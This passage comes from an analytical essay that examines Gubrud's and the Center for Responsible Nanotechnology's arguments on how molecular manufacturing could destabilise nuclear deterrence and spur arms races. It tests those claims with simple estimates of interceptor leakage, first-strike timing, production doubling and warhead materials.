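During the Cold War, missile submarines could hide, but rival surface fleets could watch and attack each other from close range. Gubrud expected rival forces to face each other this way underwater too. Enormous numbers of small sensors would make it impossible to hide anything as large as a Trident submarine. Armed devices of many sizes would follow, until the opposing forces were in contact "throughout the volume of the sea".

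If both sides had devices spread through the ocean, an attacker could send its own an encrypted order shortly before a chosen moment, when they would all strike at once. The victim could program its devices to counterattack automatically, but a warning from one part of the ocean would reach the others too late, because it cannot travel faster than light and takes time to process and relay. Gubrud concluded that the attacker's advantage would grow with the number of weapons, because each would be closer to its target and could hit it sooner.

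Freitas gives the mass of the oceans as 1.36 × 10^21 kilograms, or about 1.33 × 10^18 cubic metres of water. A trillion devices spread evenly through that volume would be about 110 metres apart. At one gram each, they would weigh a million tonnes in total, about the output of 30 doublings from one kilogram.

The table divides a fixed total mass of a million tonnes into different numbers of devices. The last column assumes that a weapon travels at 25 metres a second, about the speed of a fast torpedo.

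| Number of devices | Mass of each | Distance apart | Time to reach a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1 kilogram | 1.1 kilometres | 44 seconds |
| 10^12 | 1 gram | 110 metres | 4.4 seconds |
| 10^15 | 1 milligram | 11 metres | 0.44 seconds |

A thousand times as many devices are ten times closer together, so the time falls by a factor of ten. This supports Gubrud's claim about the trend, but the times themselves support it less well, because 4.4 seconds is long for a computer. Sound crosses 110 metres of seawater in less than a tenth of a second, so a device might detect the sound of an attack and fire back before it was hit. Very small weapons would probably be much slower than a torpedo, which would give their targets even more time to respond. A surprise attack under water would succeed without retaliation only if the weapons were much closer together or much faster than in this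 example.

Gubrud thought the argument applied even more strongly in orbit, where some weapons might use beams that travel at the speed of light. The region between 200 and 2,000 kilometres above the Earth has nearly a thousand times the volume of the oceans, so 10^12 devices there would be about 1.1 kilometres apart. Light covers that distance in less than four millionths of a second, and the target would have no warning because nothing could reach it before the beam. The target might still have time to respond if the beam had to heat it for several seconds to destroy it.

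On land, the two forces would face each other across a border, so the time needed to hit distant targets would not keep falling towards zero. Gubrud still expected very fast missiles near the border to threaten "an enormous body-blow in the first minutes of an attack". He also considered weapons that tunnelled beneath an enemy's territory, but thought underground defences could probably detect and stop them.

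### Would a surprise attack succeed?

Firing first is useful only if the attacker ends the exchange better off than the victim, as it could with multiple-warhead missiles. Suppose two countries each have half of the 10^12 devices in the ocean, and each device can attack only one target, once. If the attacker uses its whole force and destroys 99 per cent of the enemy's, it has nothing left, while the victim still has five billion devices.

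The attacker does better if its devices can fire repeatedly or if it starts with many more of them. Gubrud's two arguments reinforce each other on this second point, because a country with a few-to-one lead in production would have weapons to spare.

Even after a complete defeat at sea, the victim would still have the weapons on its own territory. Five billion one-gram devices weigh only 5,000 tonnes and might be of little use for retaliation, so the victim would rely on its home forces to threaten the attacker's cities. Destroying those forces is harder, and Gubrud discussed it mainly for a country with a large technological lead.

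*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, as the two sides invested more, the attacker gained the advantage at first and the defender later. On a border, for example, a small army could leave gaps that an invader can use, while a large enough army could guard the whole line. If the same pattern held for molecular manufacturing, the largest build-ups would favour defence, contrary to what Gubrud expected. It might not hold, though, because rival forces mixed together in the ocean have no line to guard.

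There is also little evidence that new military technologies generally favour attack. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues point out in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most writing on the subject has assumed this advantage without testing it. Gubrud did explain where the advantage would come from, but did not estimate how many weapons would survive a first strike or what they could still do.

### Would leaders feel compelled to act?

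In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, Thomas Schelling (2009) later described a similar danger in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons. He argued that countries able to rebuild their arsenals would prepare to do so at short notice and plan to attack one another's nuclear facilities. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2009), he predicted that "the urge to preempt would dominate". As in Gubrud's argument, the fear of being late creates the danger, even if nobody has yet built a weapon.

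A reply from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation questioned whether the urge to rearm would be irresistible. Governments would weigh the advantages and disadvantages first, and countries that had managed to disarm would presumably already have better relations. This is also a reasonable objection to Gubrud, but its strength depends on how quickly the factories double. If they double in ten days, a government that delays for a day will have about 7 per cent less capacity than if it had started at once. If they double in 15 minutes, a delay the length of a cabinet meeting could decide the outcome.

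The strongest restraint in Gubrud's account is nuclear retaliation. His argument about unstable confrontations takes a "purely military perspective", which leaves out the fear of nuclear war. Later in the paper he wrote that large numbers of nuclear weapons "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent" to any action likely to lead to their use. Two equal rivals could therefore have every military reason to strike first and still not dare to, which is a major concession in a paper that concludes that deterrence will become obsolete.

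Gubrud gave two reasons for doubting that this restraint would hold. A commander might believe that fighting could stay within the oceans and space while nuclear weapons deterred attacks on either side's population. And leaders might not stay calm when they could lose their forces in the disputed areas by hesitating for a few minutes. Both fears are plausible, and the crises of the Cold War give some support to the second. But both concern leaders' judgement under pressure, and one cannot infer from doubling times that nuclear deterrence would fail.

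## How could molecular manufacturing defeat a nuclear deterrent?

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud imagined a country with advanced molecular manufacturing facing one whose nuclear deterrent still relied on missiles, submarines and bombers. He suggested that the advanced country could dig shelters for its whole population, build interceptors in almost any number, and send insect-sized machines to disable its opponent's weapons. In a separate discussion of a race between equal rivals, he also described sensors so numerous that submarines could not hide, which would help a one-sided attack just as much.

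An attacker who completely blocks any one of Wohlstetter's six steps has defeated the deterrent. Governments may also fear that their deterrent is failing and build more warheads, even if it still works. The evidence for such fears and buildups is much stronger than the evidence that a shield or a swarm could prevent retaliation.

### Shelters for a whole population

Shelters would block the last of Wohlstetter's steps, which is to destroy the target. Gubrud accepted that no structure can survive inside a nuclear fireball, so he expected the shelters to be deep and widely scattered. Assembler-built machines would dig the tunnels, perhaps after tiny devices had cut fissures in the rock to save energy. Other devices would help absorb the shock wave, and closed life-support systems would let people stay below while fallout covered the surface. Self-copying factories would make such shelters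 cheap enough to protect ordinary citizens as well as officials.

Gubrud thought a country might build the system within days of a crisis starting. The digging alone makes that ambitious. If the United States gave each of its 340 million people 50 cubic metres of space, the size of a modest room, 300 metres underground, the machines would have to remove 17 cubic kilometres of rock, weighing about 46 billion tonnes. Lifting it to the surface in five days would take about 310 gigawatts, roughly three-fifths of the average output of all American power stations, and cutting the rock would take additional power. Cramped shelters with a fifth of the space would need a fifth of the power. Rivals would see the heaps of excavated rock in satellite images in either case.

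Gubrud expected such a project by a nuclear power to alarm its rivals. A country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might feel free to build shelters whenever it liked, and nuclear powers might then be unable to resist doing the same.

People would also have to reach the shelters before the warheads arrived. Gubrud hoped that new transport systems could empty cities in as little as a few hours. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the flight time of a missile from North Korea to Boston at about 40 minutes. A country caught by surprise could therefore use the shelters only if most people already lived close to them. A country planning to strike first could fill its shelters beforehand, but the evacuation would warn its opponent.

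The opponent could respond by aiming more warheads at the shelters or contaminating the surface for a long time. It could also threaten the cities. McNamara's standard for assured destruction counted industry as well as people, and shelters would not protect buildings. Nanofactories stored underground might rebuild a country quickly, making this threat less frightening. But Gubrud claimed only that shelters would improve the chances of surviving a limited nuclear exchange.

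### Interceptors in very large numbers

Interceptors would stop retaliation one step earlier, while the warheads were still on their way to their targets. Gubrud thought large numbers of small interceptors of various types could destroy a significant share of the missiles in a limited attack. Self-copying factories could supply almost any number of these interceptors.

Cheap production would help missile defence most in space. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a national missile shield broadly like the one the US government now plans would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit accounting for 60 per cent of that. The interceptors are expensive because satellites keep moving, which leaves only a few within reach of a launch site at any moment. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the CBO's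 example requires 20 interceptors within reach of ten missiles, and each satellite would need replacing about every five years.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* gives a price of $22 million per satellite. If the constellation grows in proportion to the attack, stopping 1,000 missiles launched together from one region would take about 780,000 satellites, which would cost $17 trillion at that price. Factories that could copy themselves might remove most of this expense.

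The defender would still have to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose that 1,000 warheads face three layers of defence, and each layer stops 90 per cent of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, each warhead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through all three, so the defender should expect one to arrive. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives the chance that none arrives as:

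**K^W**

If a defence has a chance K of destroying any one warhead, its chance of destroying all W warheads is K^W. With K at 0.999 and 1,000 warheads, that is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, the defence must cut each warhead's chance of getting through from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

| Independent layers | Chance that one warhead gets through | Expected leaks from 1,000 | Chance of no leak |
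|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 100 | almost zero |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

Five layers would therefore be enough, and a country with nanofactories could probably afford them. It could also make up for inaccurate interceptors by building more. In the late 1990s, designers expected a single interceptor to succeed 80 to 85 per cent of the time, but Wilkening reports that American Patriot interceptors apparently managed only 9 to 25 per cent in the 1991 Gulf War. At those rates, a layer would need about 8 to 25 interceptors per warhead to stop 90 per cent of the warheads, or at most 25,000 interceptors against 1,000 warheads.

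All these figures assume that failures are independent. Layers often share the same weaknesses, however, and a warhead that fools one may fool them all. Wilkening accounts for this by splitting K into two parts:

**K = T × (1 − (1 − k)^n)**

T is the chance that the defence tracks the warhead and recognises it as one. Each of the n interceptors fired at it then has a chance k of destroying it. Firing more interceptors brings the part in brackets closer to 1, but K can never exceed T.

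If one warhead in a hundred looks like a decoy to every layer, T is 0.99. About ten of the 1,000 warheads then get through, however many interceptors the defender builds, and the chance of stopping them all is 0.004 per cent. The defender also cannot be 99 per cent sure of stopping every warhead if there is a 2 per cent chance that a fault will disable the whole system.

An attacker can create linked failures deliberately. The American Physical Society describes how a missile could release many aluminium-coated balloons and hide its warhead inside one of them. The light balloons and the heavy warhead follow the same path in space because there is almost no air to slow them. A defender with unlimited interceptors could shoot at every balloon, but only if it could see them all. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across, and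 radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it. Gubrud also recognised that warheads designed to explode when attacked could blast a hole in the defences for others to pass through.

How much it matters if a single warhead gets through depends on what it takes to deter a government. By McNamara's standard of 400 delivered weapons, a single layer from the table would defeat a force of 1,000 warheads. But the American Physical Society estimates that one warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. Leaders who would not accept that loss for any gain from an attack would need the fifth layer.

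Gubrud wrote that a country that combined interceptors with shelters and weapons for a disarming strike could probably defeat "even the present United States with assured impunity". The combination is much more effective than interceptors alone, but the defence then depends on how well the first strike works. If that strike destroys 99 per cent of 1,000 warheads before launch, only ten are left, and three independent layers of interceptors have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all.

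### Saboteurs the size of insects

Gubrud's most original suggestion was to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before anyone could launch them. The weapons would then fail Wohlstetter's second step, which was to survive an attack. Devices as small as tiny insects would enter the country secretly. They might swarm over its weapons at a prearranged time or quietly disable them "at critical points". This would need far less explosive power than a nuclear attack on silos, and there would be no missiles in flight to warn the victim.

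The devices would have to disable nearly everything at almost the same time. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that Russia has about 1,800 strategic warheads deployed on missiles and at bomber bases. If the devices disabled 99 per cent of them, 18 would remain. An attacker that counted on interceptors to stop those 18 would be relying on two untested systems.

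Secrecy would be just as difficult, for the same mathematical reason that a shield is likely to leak. Suppose the devices enter 400 sites, and the defender has a 1 per cent chance of finding them at each. The chance that they remain hidden at every site is 0.99^400, or less than 2 per cent. The attacker could be 99 per cent sure of secrecy only if the chance of discovery at each site was no more than about 1 in 40,000.

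The victim could defend itself without molecular manufacturing. Filters in computer chip factories already stop particles far smaller than an insect. Armed forces could seal missile silos in a similar way, inspect what goes in, and move their mobile launchers often. None of this would be foolproof, because people, cables and spare parts still have to get in.

Finding the devices could be as dangerous as missing them. Countries usually tolerate spying in peacetime, but Gubrud wrote that discovering such an invasion might be a country's last warning before it was "irreversibly disarmed". A government that found machines in one silo would have to wonder about all the others. It might put its remaining forces on alert, or start a nuclear war by launching them, even if the machines were there only to listen or the sabotage would never have worked.

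### Sensors that find submarines

Gubrud expected sensors to fill the oceans. Like the saboteurs, they would threaten the survival of the retaliatory force, by exposing its submarines. The attacker would also need weapons close enough to use the information.

A sensor network might take surprisingly little material. The oceans cover about 361 million square kilometres. If each sensor could detect a quiet submarine a kilometre away, roughly 140 million would cover the whole surface. At a kilogram each, they would weigh 140,000 tonnes, a mass that one kilogram would reach after about 27 doublings. On Phoenix's energy estimate, making them would use about as much electricity as American power stations generate in two days.

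The sensors would be hard to design. They would have to recognise a submarine built to be silent, hold their positions against currents and get enough power to run for months. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so they would have to report by sound or by sending something to the surface, and either could reveal their positions. The network would also have to track every submarine continuously, because a day-old position would not be enough to attack one.

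Small nuclear powers would be in the most danger. Kristensen and Norris reported in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) that Britain kept one submarine on patrol at a time, with up to 48 warheads. An attacker who found that submarine would have found the whole British force at sea. Against a larger fleet, the attacker would have to destroy several submarines almost simultaneously, before any could fire.

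Navies could respond by keeping submarines in guarded home waters and clearing those waters of sensors. They could also use decoys that sounded like submarines, or spread their missiles among many smaller vessels. These measures would be most useful early on, because Gubrud thought submarines would no longer be able to hide only after a build-up had reached "saturation levels". A country that had just built its first nanofactories would not yet be able to find submarines.

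### Why Gubrud doubted a disarming attack

Gubrud compared his own scenarios to *Dr. Strangelove*. In them, he assumed that one side would develop and deploy extremely powerful weapons while the other remained "stagnant and complacent". He thought such a large lead implausible because he expected several countries to reach molecular manufacturing at about the same time.

This argument is persuasive when applied to the United States, China and Russia, which watch each other closely and would all try to join the race. It is less persuasive for North Korea, because a large lead over one small nuclear power is much more likely than a lead over everyone. North Korea has about 60 warheads, according to Kristensen and colleagues. If all 60 survived to face three independent layers of defence, each stopping 90 per cent of the warheads that reached it, there would be a 94 per cent chance that none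 got through.

Gubrud's view that nuclear weapons would keep their power until nanotechnology was highly refined is easier to defend. Even a country with excellent technology would have to trust that it worked, because it could test its devices on copies of the enemy's weapons but could not rehearse the whole attack on the real ones. American missile defence gives some idea of the uncertainty. The American Physical Society found that after more than 65 years of work and about $400 billion, the United States had no system that had proved effective against realistic long-range missile threats. The government fielded most of its current long-range interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test.

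Radiation is another obstacle, because a single particle can break an essential bond in a machine whose parts are only a few atoms wide. Gubrud expected early nanosystems to be especially sensitive. Engineers could make later ones tougher, but this would substantially reduce their performance, and they would probably still not withstand weapons designed to produce extreme radioactivity.

A country that expected an attack could exploit this weakness by building nuclear weapons that spread long-lasting contamination over a whole region. Gubrud noted that they would poison the environment against nanomachines "and incidentally, life". They would work best against devices on land or in the air. A few metres of water stop most radiation, so sensors in the deep ocean would be largely safe. Few governments would want to contaminate their own missile fields to destroy sabotage devices, so the threat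 is more credible as retaliation than as a way to clear those devices.

### Could threatened states build millions of warheads?

Gubrud expected countries that were behind to protect themselves mainly by building more nuclear weapons, hiding them better and finding new ways past defences. This would "prolong the reign of nuclear deterrence". He thought that with conventional technology and about a decade, countries such as China and India could each have tens of thousands of warheads, and the United States could build hundreds of thousands. He found "warhead counts in the millions" easy to imagine with advanced nanotechnology.

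He wrote that the world had made about 125,000 nuclear weapons since 1945, and Kristensen and Norris later reached nearly the same total. But his figure for the peak stockpile in the mid-1980s, close to 50,000, is too low. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 70,300 in 1986. The error does not weaken his argument, since a higher peak shows that the superpowers could sustain larger arsenals than he realised.

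Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine countries together had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles and available for use. A million warheads would be more than 80 times the current total.

More warheads would make an effective shield much harder to build. Against a million warheads, three independent layers that each stopped 90 per cent of those reaching them would let through about 1,000. The defender would need eight such layers for a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, and each layer would need a thousand times as many interceptors as it needed against 1,000 warheads. The defender could build these if it had enough factories, so a larger arsenal alone would not guarantee that deterrence survived. But the attacker would only have to get a few warheads through, and it would have a million chances to find a weakness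 that all eight layers shared.

Making a million warheads would be harder than Gubrud suggested, because molecular manufacturing rearranges atoms and cannot turn one element into another. A factory that could build the missiles would still need plutonium or enriched uranium for the warheads. If each warhead uses four kilograms of plutonium, a million need 4,000 tonnes. A reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so making 4,000 tonnes in a year would take about 11 terawatts of reactor heat, more than half of the world's current energy use.

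Uranium would also be difficult to obtain. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per warhead, a million warheads would require at least 3.5 million tonnes of natural uranium, even with no waste. That is roughly 60 years of mining at the present rate. The oceans contain far more, but only at about three milligrams per cubic metre. Molecular manufacturing might eventually make extraction and enrichment cheap, and this may be the more worrying prospect, because small, inexpensive enrichment plants would be easier for other countries or groups to hide.

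A rapid increase to tens of thousands is more plausible. Kristensen and colleagues report that the United States has about 5,000 intact warheads and stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled ones. It might reuse many of these cores without making any plutonium, if it had new missiles and enough other components. China and India have no comparable store, so they would depend more on the decade that Gubrud allowed them. They would have to start long before a rival's nanofactories were ready, because a rival that could arm in weeks would not wait ten years for them to catch up.

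States also do not build every weapon they can. Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads but has only about 90, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and no country apart from the United States and Russia sees a need for more than a few hundred. This is good evidence that cheaper production would not automatically lead to enormous arsenals, but weaker evidence about a world with molecular manufacturing. A few hundred warheads are enough today because their owners expect some to survive an attack and reach their targets, and Gubrud's four methods would undermine that expectation.

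### Fear of a shield that does not yet work

Governments usually react to a threat to their deterrent before it becomes real. The American Physical Society points out that missile defence gives decisive protection only when it is almost perfect, but affects the arms race immediately. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2016, Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attack that American defences should be able to stop, which opened the way to defences against the full Russian and Chinese forces. American interceptors still cannot reliably stop a North Korean attack, but their deployment gives Russia and China a reason to build more missiles and develop new weapons that could evade future defences.

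China's recent build-up fits this pattern. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads in 2025, and report a US assessment that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. They think that if China deploys some warheads with these forces, together with an early-warning system, it would do so to strengthen its ability to retaliate. American missile defence may be only one reason for the build-up, since China also faces more accurate American weapons and has wider ambitions. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* says that China and Russia may similarly develop weapons to counter the planned American shield, but that the decision to build it is very unlikely to provoke them into a nuclear attack.

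Gubrud thought this kind of fear was the main reason to expect a nanotechnology arms race, because every country would want to make sure that no rival gained the lead needed to disarm it. The missile defence record supports him on this point, and it also suggests that frightened governments tend to add weapons and hide them better. These reactions are expensive and risky, but they preserve the ability to retaliate.

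Gubrud's own forecast also implies that countries would still see value in nuclear deterrence. He wrote that a nanotechnology arms race might lead to widespread nuclear proliferation and arsenals of hundreds of thousands or millions of warheads. Countries would hardly build that many if they thought deterrence was obsolete. The result, he wrote, would be a new "balance of terror", far more frightening than the old one and perhaps still unstable.

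### Could the technology help nuclear disarmament?

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, were much more hopeful. They tried to estimate whether molecular manufacturing would benefit society overall, and counted help with nuclear disarmament among its largest potential benefits, comparable to help with climate change.

They argued that most states now prefer precise weapons with low explosive power, which achieve military aims with fewer deaths. Such weapons are expensive, which is one reason countries such as Russia still rely on nuclear arms. Molecular manufacturing would make precise conventional weapons cheap, so nuclear powers could give up their warheads and still deter attack. If deterrence then failed, the war would not cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests.

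Umbrello and Baum also doubted that an arms race was inevitable. Only about ten of some 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those competed without limit. This usefully corrects Gubrud, who treated a race as very likely once the technology was within reach. But cost and technical difficulty account for some of that restraint, and molecular manufacturing would reduce both.

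Umbrello and Baum were more worried about hostile states and terrorist groups, which might build powerful arsenals small enough to hide. Better sensors could help other countries find these weapons. Weighing this danger against the benefits of disarmament, they tentatively expected the military effects to be good overall, though they thought the two might cancel out.

The trend Umbrello and Baum relied on has weakened since 2018. Their evidence included a 2010 American policy review that gave nuclear weapons a smaller role. According to Kristensen and Korda, military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, partly because of revised estimates, and all nine nuclear powers are modernising their forces. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. This does not refute Umbrello and Baum, because precise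 weapons are still expensive and they never claimed that cost was the only obstacle.

A more serious difficulty is that cheap, accurate missiles are also good weapons for destroying another country's nuclear forces. If Russia reduced its arsenal while the United States built such missiles by the thousand, Russia might see its remaining warheads as easier targets. A smaller number of warheads would also be easier to intercept. The three-layer defence that has a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of 1,000 warheads has a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 100. Gubrud had already written in 1997 that nanotechnology could eventually undermine nuclear deterrence if the number of weapons remained limited.

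Disarmament would therefore be safest if both sides also limited the conventional weapons and defences that could threaten a shrinking arsenal. Any conventional force that replaced nuclear weapons as a deterrent would also have to survive a first strike and would face the same saboteurs, sensors and interceptors.

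## What did the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology add?

After founding the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002, Phoenix and Treder compared nanofactory weapons with nuclear weapons point by point and expanded Gubrud's remark that world trade would decline. They also proposed ways to control the factories.

The Center's founders told Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, that it had no paid positions and that they worked on it instead of pursuing professional careers. They had recently recruited a task force of more than 60 people to write essays on nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Eleven new nanotech essays from CRN* lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the authors.

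Phoenix and Treder wanted molecular manufacturing to arrive as fast as safety allowed, because they thought that if responsible people held back, irresponsible ones would build it. The first two of their five conditions for responsible development were preventing an arms race and preventing any country, alliance or company from gaining a monopoly. Phoenix's later work suggests these two conditions are hard to meet together.

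### What Phoenix calculated

The Center's best-supported claims concern the speed of production. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, a paper first presented to a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, explained why very small machines could copy themselves quickly. A machine one-tenth as long has one-thousandth of the mass. It can also work about ten times as fast, because its parts have less distance to travel. If each operation adds the same amount of material, the time a machine needs to produce its own mass therefore depends on the fourth power of its length:

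**time ∝ length^4**

Phoenix began with a scanning probe microscope, an instrument that can move single atoms with a fine tip. A two-kilogram microscope ten centimetres long that places ten carbon atoms a second would need about 10^25 seconds, or 300 million billion years, to place its own mass. If it were a million times smaller, it would work 10^24 times faster relative to its mass and finish in ten seconds. Phoenix made an arithmetic slip and gave 100 seconds, which understated the speed of his machines.

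This result applies only to a single tool, and a complete factory would take much longer, as Phoenix's 2003 design showed.

Phoenix and Treder discussed production again in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). They estimated that nanofactories would use about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product and called this comparable to refining aluminium. Aluminium smelters use about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so the comparison is fair only if nanofactory products are more than ten times lighter than the aluminium products they replace. Phoenix expected most nanofactory products to be at least 100 times lighter than today's.

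None of these calculations shows who would win a war or whether deterrence would fail. The 2008 chapter acknowledges that nobody seemed to have published a detailed study of nanofactory weapons. In *Military Implications of Molecular Manufacturing* (2006), an article for the website Nanotechnology Now, Phoenix wrote that nobody knew whether sensors could detect tiny robots, whether armour could stop them, or whether the side with better design software would have an overwhelming advantage. The Center's claims about war are therefore based mainly on a comparison with nuclear weapons and assumptions about how governments behave.

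### Nuclear and nanofactory weapons compared

In the 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix observed that nuclear technology has only a few uses, which has allowed a fairly small international effort to control it. In 2006 he gave a longer list of differences between nuclear technology and molecular manufacturing.

| | Nuclear weapons | Nanofactory weapons |
|---|---|---|
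| Building | Difficult | Easy |
| Testing | Easy for others to monitor | Often easy to hide |
| Damage | Indiscriminate and lasting | Fairly easy to control and switch off |
| Useful life | Long | Very short |
| Peaceful uses | Almost none | Nearly every design has one |
| Use outside war | Almost none | Police would use them often |
| Storage and use | Easier to stockpile than to use | Easier to use than to stockpile |

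Phoenix concluded that an arms race with nanofactory weapons would be less stable than the nuclear one. He thought the nuclear race was also unsafe, because on several occasions a single person or a lucky event had prevented an attack. But he said little about how each difference between the two races would lead to war, and some of the differences could make war less likely.

If weapons were **easy to build**, more countries could join the arms race, and each new one could come into conflict with any of the others. The two Cold War superpowers formed one pair of rivals. Today's nine nuclear powers form 36 pairs, and 30 countries would form 435. If every pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to war each year, the chance of at least one war in a year would be 3.5 per cent with nine countries and 35 per cent with 30. Most pairs of countries have no reason to fight, so the real increase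 would be smaller.

Phoenix and Treder also thought that a small "starter" nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum. A large arsenal would be harder to hide because of the electricity needed to make it. At 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a million tonnes of weapons would take as much electricity as all American power stations generate in about 17 days. But one megawatt, roughly what 800 American homes use, could produce 120 kilograms a day, enough for more than 120,000 of the flying guns Phoenix imagined, which weighed less than a gram each. Inspectors might notice preparations for a major war and still miss enough weapons for sabotage or mass murder.

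Secret testing would leave governments unsure what their rivals could do. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) accepted that this uncertainty might make them more cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to attack before a rival was ready. He did not explain which effect would be stronger. Governments would also have some reason to reveal their weapons, because a secret weapon cannot deter an attack.

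**Rapid obsolescence** would give a country that was ahead a reason to use its weapons before they went out of date, and a country that was behind more reason to wait. But retaliatory weapons do not have to be modern. A hydrogen bomb from the 1960s could still destroy a city if it reached one. Obsolescence would threaten deterrence only if older weapons could no longer survive an attack or get past new defences, and Phoenix did not show that this would happen.

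**Civilian and police uses** would make a ban hard to enforce, because a factory making medical robots could switch to weapons. This is a serious problem for arms control, but not by itself a reason for countries to fight. Neighbouring countries already own aircraft and computers, which also have military uses, without going to war over them.

**Ease of use** is the most convincing difference. Leaders might be more willing to use weapons that they could aim precisely and switch off afterwards. Phoenix and Treder added that robot soldiers would reduce the attacker's losses. But governments could switch these weapons off to end a war that had started by accident. Phoenix also thought governments might tolerate small attacks that destroyed only machines. Small wars would probably become more common, but it is less clear that they would grow into large ones.

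Phoenix's claim that the weapons would be hard to stockpile matters less than it seems, because a country could store factories and design files instead. Phoenix and Treder made this point themselves in 2008.

### Why deterrence might survive

Phoenix thought it would be almost impossible to protect civilians from a determined attack with nanofactory weapons. To do so, a government would have to seal them off almost completely from the outside world. In an all-out war between two countries with nanofactories, he expected civilians to die long before either side lost its ability to fight.

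Weapons that can outlast a country's population would preserve a form of mutual assured destruction, because the country could retaliate even after a devastating attack. Two countries with such weapons could deter each other without nuclear weapons.

Phoenix gave a better reason to doubt deterrence when he wrote that it works only if the opponent has a comparable amount to lose. A terrorist group with a nanofactory might have no cities to threaten. In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder (2005) also warned of "untraceable weapons of mass destruction", and a country cannot threaten retaliation if it does not know who attacked it. War could also start by accident. Like Gubrud, Phoenix believed that rival forces mixed together could not remain stable for long, because one side would sooner or later respond to an attack it had only imagined.

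### Fighting a country with nuclear weapons

Phoenix wrote only a few sentences about a war between a country with nanofactories and one that relied on a nuclear arsenal. He expected the nuclear power to lose quickly if political pressure or missile defences kept it from using its nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but he did not explain how the defences would stop nearly every warhead, which is the hardest part of the problem.

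He also thought that a country with nanofactories could keep fighting after a nuclear attack. It could spread its factories over a wide area, and the factories that survived could copy themselves. Twenty doublings would turn one kilogram of machinery into about 1,000 tonnes, which would take ten days if each doubling took 12 hours. If the factories had to build their own power supply and doubled every ten days, it would take about 200 days, which would still be a very fast recovery.

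Phoenix gave good reasons to think that a nuclear power might lose a war even after using its weapons, but deterrence does not require it to win. Nanofactories could replace destroyed industry but not the people killed, so the threat of killing tens of millions would probably still discourage an attack.

### How much would a short lead be worth?

Gubrud expected several countries to develop molecular manufacturing at about the same time. In their 2008 chapter, Phoenix and Treder replied that this was unclear and that "even a few months' advantage could be decisive".

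They gave no calculation for this claim, but estimates of slower growth provide some support for it. If energy limits allow production to double every ten days to a month, a three-month head start would give the leader an advantage of between 8 to 1 and 512 to 1. This assumes that the leader keeps growing without running short of land or materials, and that its rivals do nothing to stop it.

Phoenix and Treder feared that the first country with nanofactories would try to take the technology away from everyone else. If all governments expected this, they argued, the first country to build nanofactories would know that it was first, because any country that had built them earlier would already have attacked it. That certainty would encourage it to attack at once.

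This reasoning fails if an earlier country hesitated, kept its factories secret, or decided not to attack, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly. Phoenix and Treder also left out nuclear retaliation at this point in the argument, although several of the most likely targets already have nuclear weapons.

They nevertheless considered it highly probable that the century would bring a global war with nanofactory weapons, domination by a government that had them, or both. They asserted, without a supporting estimate, that these outcomes "seem to follow directly" from the technology's military potential. In the next sentence they urged readers to examine the argument about arms races carefully. They warned that if it was wrong but people believed it, it could lead to "unnecessary and destructive attempts at pre-emption".

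### Would less trade mean more war?

Treder believed that mutual assured destruction and trade between countries had prevented a third world war, and that nanofactories would threaten both. Like Gubrud, he expected self-sufficient countries to have less reason to stay on good terms.

Treder also feared that turmoil from the change itself could lead to violence. He pointed out that China received more than $40 billion a year in foreign investment, and that its economy could suffer badly if other countries stopped buying its goods.

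Phoenix and Treder later added that war would become less expensive for the winner. A country today may gain more by trading with an undamaged neighbour than by conquering a ruined one. If nanofactories could rebuild the neighbour quickly, the country would have less reason to avoid war. Countries could still trade designs and other information, but easy copying might lead to new disputes over theft.

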